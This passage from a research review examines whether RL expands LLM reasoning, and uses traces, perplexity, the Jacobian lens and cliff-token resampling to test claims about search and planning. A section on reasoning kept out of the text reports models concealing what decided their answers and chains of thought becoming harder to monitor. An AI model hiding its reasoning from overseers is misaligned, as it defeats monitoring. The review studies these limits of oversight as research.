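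- Zhai and Shao (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, studied agents that use tools over several rounds. The trained agent's lead grew with the number of attempts instead of disappearing.
- *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL directly to an unfinished base model and raised its scores at both 1 and 32 attempts. It suggests that sharpening occurs when a model has already studied solutions to the same questions. This can't explain the mathematics results of Yue and colleagues, who also used models trained directly from the base, and many crossings appear only after 32 attempts.

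The largest model in the mathematics comparisons has 32 billion parameters, and the comparisons include no frontier model of late 2026. Small and medium-sized models trained on pass-or-fail rewards in mathematics lose a little coverage at large *k* in some cases but not in others. The robot puzzles show that this loss is not a general limit on RL.

### Reach and method

The curves of Yue and colleagues support a claim about which problems a model can solve within *k* attempts under a given token limit. They also claim that the trained model's reasoning paths were already in the base model. That claim is about how the model produces its answers, so it needs other evidence. They report that all 19 AIME problems that one trained model solved were among the 23 that its base model solved, but two models can solve the same problem by different methods.

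Their more direct evidence is perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds a text. For a text of *T* tokens with probabilities *P*ₜ, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_t\right)$$

The base model assigned the trained model's answers about the same perplexity as the more typical of its own. This comparison used 16 answers to each of only two problems. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, so a single decisive but improbable idea may barely change it. One token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token solution by only about 1.4%, yet the base model would almost never write that solution.

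Chess allows a closer look because a program can check every move. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on human games, then on written-out lines of play, and finally with RL on chess puzzles. If RL only sharpened the model's existing preferences, each move's new probability should be roughly its old probability raised to a fixed power and rescaled. That rule fitted only moderately well, and the best power varied a lot between positions. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened right moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a right move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, and sometimes strengthened a wrong one. These opposite changes were not visible in the larger models' coverage at 16 attempts, which hardly changed. Still, a move with a 4% chance turns up within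 16 attempts about half the time, so Yue and colleagues could fairly call its rise sharpening.

Experiments that control what a model has practised are better at distinguishing a new method from an old one. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned to solve single algebra problems and then trained with RL on chains of several. RL helped only if the earlier training had included some two-part chains, even though the models already had the separate skills. The paper notes that this conflicts with a 2025 result in which RL taught a model to combine skills it already had. *OMEGA* (2025) found that RL improved one geometry skill by nearly 70 points from a starting score of 13%, but on a matrix task, RL undid the base model's unusually good performance on unfamiliar problems.

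Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) examined the solutions themselves in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* They used CountDown, a puzzle in which the solver combines numbers to reach a target, and represented each solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. After RL, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on and built trees with shapes they had not seen in training, which suggests they were reusing the smaller calculations in new combinations. The models learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and remained unreliable on some lopsided shapes. Two models with the same pass@k could differ in all these ways.

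## Checking a claim against reasoning traces and internal activity

Park and colleagues could distinguish models with equal scores because they examined the models' solutions. A reasoning model's chain of thought offers more evidence of this kind, because it preserves the order of events, which an aggregate curve discards. Establishing whether those written events produced the answer is harder, so researchers also examine the network's internal activity.

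### Coding what a model writes

To claim that a trace contains search, a researcher needs rules for recognising search. In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) describe a problem as a set of states, like the junctions of the maze, with permitted moves between them. They call an exploration systematic if it makes only permitted moves, reaches a solution and contains no unnecessary states. A dead end can be a necessary state, because visiting it rules out an option.

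Ordinary prose is hard to code this way, so Lu and colleagues chose eight tasks with known solution methods and made the models write each step in a fixed notation so that a program could check it. The errors they distinguish include returning to the wrong earlier state, retrying something that has already failed, and skipping some of the possibilities.

One of the tasks was to make 24 from the numbers 12, 13, 2 and 8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, got 19, and returned to the same calculation several times before it found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). A score would show only that it succeeded. QwQ-32B repeated one loop 90 times until it ran out of tokens.

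Lu and colleagues also show why careless search can go unnoticed on small problems. Suppose a solver explores a tree with *d* two-way choices and *m* solutions, and follows each branch that it needs with probability *q*. In their model, it finds a solution with probability

$$1-\left(1-q^{\,d-1}\right)^m$$

With *q* = 0.9 and ten solutions, the solver succeeds 99% of the time at depth 10, 77% at depth 20 and 15% at depth 40.

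They then asked six models, including o3, to list every different ordering of a list with repeated items. All six found a smaller share as the number of orderings grew, and the researchers concluded that current reasoning models wander. The traces do show repeated and skipped states, but the general conclusion rests largely on a curve of score against difficulty, which other processes could also produce. For example, a model that worked through the orderings in perfect sequence would find a falling share if it reached its token limit, which was 32,768 for the three smallest models. The definition of systematic search is also strict, since it excludes a flawless search that runs out of budget before reaching a solution.

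Language models can label the steps in reasoning traces written in ordinary prose. Karpov, Anokhin and colleagues (2026) had models do this in *Modeling LLM Reasoning Dynamics with Structural Representations*. The models labeled short events, such as backtracking, a completed subgoal or a failed attempt, separately from the longer activity around them, such as derivation or verification. Separate labels matter because about a quarter of the checks took place outside any stretch of verification.

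The model changed its activity in the next segment after 37% of failed attempts, compared with 12% of similar points without a failed attempt. It did so after 28% of completed subgoals, compared with 7% of similar points without one. Traces like these would be written both by a model that responds to failure and works part by part and by one that has only learned the style of human problem-solving, in which "that doesn't work" usually comes before a change of approach. The labels can also be wrong. Karpov and colleagues found substantial errors when they audited a compact labelling model that they used in some of their experiments.

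### Reasoning that stays out of the text

A reasoning trace can leave out what decided the answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

Models can also calculate without writing any of the calculation down. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The output contained only the sentence, but the researchers could read "nine" and then "seven" from successive layers of the network.

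Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The absence of backtracking in a frontier model's text is therefore becoming weaker evidence that the model did not search.

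Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model could not have solved the problem without writing out the steps. A network has a fixed number of layers, so a calculation with thousands of dependent steps has to pass intermediate results through the text. An evaluator can check whether a particular result matters by altering it and seeing whether the answer changes. Even then, the answer may depend on the numbers in the text but not on a nearby sentence such as "let me try another approach."

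### Changing a planned word

Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if it represents a later word and that representation affects the words leading up to it. Gurnee and colleagues tested for such a representation in a rhyming couplet, using a method they call the Jacobian lens.

A network's activity at one layer is a long list of numbers, or vector, *h*. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the direction in which a small change to *h* makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later. The researchers averaged this effect over a thousand prompts to separate the model's general readiness to produce a word from the word's use in one text.

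When Sonnet 4.5 was given the line "The soldier marched into the night,", the lens showed the word *fight* before the model had written any of the second line. Without intervention, the model continued "Prepared to face the coming fight."

The researchers then exchanged *fight* for *light* inside the network. If the columns of the matrix *V* are the directions for the two words, and *V*⁺ is its pseudoinverse, the amounts of the two words in *h* are *c* = *V*⁺*h*. The altered activity is

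$$h' = h + V\left(\sigma(c)-c\right)$$

where σ swaps the two amounts. The rest of *h* stays the same. The model now ended the line with "morning light" instead of "coming fight". Because "morning" comes before the rhyme, changing the representation of a later word had changed an earlier one.

Adding *light* to the network's activity might instead favour "morning" by association, without any plan, because *light* often follows "morning". A single couplet cannot exclude this explanation, but an earlier Anthropic study from 2025 makes it less likely. In that study, Claude 3.5 Haiku was going to end a line with "a starving rabbit". When researchers suppressed its representation of *rabbit*, it wrote "a powerful habit", although they had added nothing that would favour "powerful".

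Gurnee and colleagues had to intervene on the model's activity because a concept that the lens can read there may play no part in the task. They gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped *Spanish* for *French* in its activity. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, even though the lens had shown *Spanish* in both tasks.

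The network may also be using a concept that the lens does not show. For example, the model could break lines of text at the right width while the lens showed no numbers at all. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, add that some positions in the text contribute noise that corrupts the lens's average, and they describe an improved version.

A larger test used 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, such as the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Swapping *spider* for *ant* changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the predicted answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the change in answer did not occur simply because the direction for *spider* contained some of the direction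 for *8*.

The lens also revealed something like decomposition within a single pass through the network. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 rose to the top of the readout at successively deeper layers. Further interventions confirmed that the model used them at those depths. This example shows no separate check of the parts, and a three-step calculation is much simpler than a long proof.

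### Small networks that look ahead

Board games make future steps easier to identify because each one corresponds to a place on the board. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues studied the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, running it without the usual tree search. In positions with a single best line of play, a small model trained to read the network's activity (a probe) predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. They also replaced the activity on individual squares with activity from a slightly different position. Doing this on the square where that later move would land especially damaged the network's choice of first move.

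Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in 2025 in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Using probes on the network's activity, the researchers could predict where it would later move and push boxes, and they could steer it along a different route by writing that route into its activity. Extra computation before the first move improved both the internal plan and the results. The rise in score with compute did reflect planning in this case, but the researchers needed the probes and interventions to establish that.

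A trained network may also search many routes at once instead of following one and backing out of dead ends. Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to find a path through a graph. With suitable training examples, the networks learned to store, for each point, a set of points reachable from it. Each layer merged these sets, so the networks explored many routes at once without backtracking, and the distance covered could grow exponentially with the number of layers.

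As the graphs grew, the task became harder for the networks to learn, and neither adding parameters nor writing out the search solved this. This is a reason not to assume that any given large model has learned to search, but it does not establish a limit for frontier models, whose training is far more varied. The positive results do not necessarily generalize either, because Leela and the Sokoban network play games in which researchers know what a future move is and where to look for it. Researchers do not have comparable knowledge of the possible next ideas in a mathematical proof.

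### More than one explanation inside

Looking inside a network can support more than one explanation of how it works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on logical functions, using networks small enough for a program to enumerate many possible explanations. One network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute this as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A".

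The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that reproduced its behaviour perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps, for more than 45,000 explanations in all. Intervening on the network's activity did not narrow these down to one. The researchers took two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where changing the activity had exactly the effect expected under one of the algorithms. They found 159 such matches, including matches for both algorithms.

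When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. Another reply is to set stricter tests that also account for the parts an explanation leaves out. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. They acknowledge that large language models may differ from these toy networks, but think that anyone who relies on that difference should justify it.

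Rival explanations weaken the claim that a model plans only if they differ on whether it plans. Two accounts of the couplet could locate the rhyme in different neurons and still both imply that its representation affects the earlier words. Rival explanations are a much bigger problem for a claim about the exact algorithm. A claim of planning could also be wrong because the method behind it may find structure in anything. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that common methods, including some causal ones, can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. They recommend testing each finding against explicit alternatives, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they compared the depths at which their swaps took effect.

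Researchers can still fully explain only the smallest networks, while frontier models have many billions of parameters. Hilton (2026), in *AlgZoo*, reports that the largest network the Alignment Research Center believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. A substantial effort to understand a network with 432 parameters did not succeed.

In December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining networks, because full explanations had proved difficult and safety work needed usable tools sooner. Translating internal activity into text was going better, but it was not reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

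In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata is more optimistic and proposes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can understand most individual neurons, even in very large models. An early image network had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, but after ordinary improvements to its design, at least 99% of them were easy to interpret. Even if the hypothesis holds, knowing what each neuron responds to is only a start towards knowing whether thousands of them together carry out a search.

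### A wrong turn and a recovery

When a claim about mechanism is much narrower than a complete account, the different kinds of evidence can settle it together. For example, they can show whether a model recovered from trouble during a particular run. *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides this evidence for an attempt by Qwen3-4B at the first problem of the 2025 AIME.

The score shows only that the final answer was right. In the trace, the model miscalculates a value as 443, then later writes "But wait" and makes a correction. The trace shows that the model made an error, but not whether the error could have made the final answer wrong or whether the correction helped.

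Ko and colleagues therefore cut the trace after each token and had the model continue from there 64 times. The share of continuations that reached the right answer estimates the chance of success at that point. This chance fell from 69% to 34% at one token and later from 44% to 16% at another. Once the model had written "But wait" and begun to correct its arithmetic, the chance rose to 80%. Each estimate has a standard error of about five or six percentage points, so sampling noise cannot explain the rise from 16% to 80%.

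The model had been heading for a wrong answer but recovered within the run. The score alone could not show this, the trace could not show how likely the model had been to fail, and the success rates would not have shown what the model was doing when they rose. The trace would also have misled a reader about where the problem began, because neither sharp drop in the success rate occurred at the miscalculated value.

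Results from many traces give the method some support. Ko and colleagues call a token a cliff if it lowers the chance of success by more than ten percentage points plus a margin for sampling error. They took wrong attempts that contained a cliff and sampled new continuations from just before and just after the first one. For Llama-3.1-8B on school arithmetic, 60% of the continuations from before the cliff were right, compared with 23% from after it. The model could often have solved these problems before a single token sharply reduced its chances.

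The qualification is that many of the individual cliffs are probably false alarms. For Qwen3-8B, 48% of them were tokens that the model was more than 99% certain to write. But the chance of success before a token is an average over the possible next tokens *v*, weighted by their probabilities:

$$p_{\text{before}}=\sum_v P(v)\,p_{\text{after}}(v)$$

When the model writes a token that had a 99% probability, its chance of success can fall by at most one percentage point. Larger measured drops at such tokens must therefore come from noise. Near a 50% chance of success, the test would raise a false alarm about once every 360 tokens, and a trace can contain thousands of tokens. These errors do not explain the gap between 60% and 23%, because the researchers measured it with new continuations, and false alarms would make it smaller.

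The AIME recovery also doesn't show whether the model repaired the faulty step or abandoned the calculation and began a fresh one in the same text. The 80% chance of success after the correction is not far above the 69% before the first drop, so a fresh start could account for it. An evaluator could test this by cutting the text off just before the correction, deleting the failed calculation, and letting the model continue from there. If the success rate stayed the same, the model would not have needed its failed work to recover.
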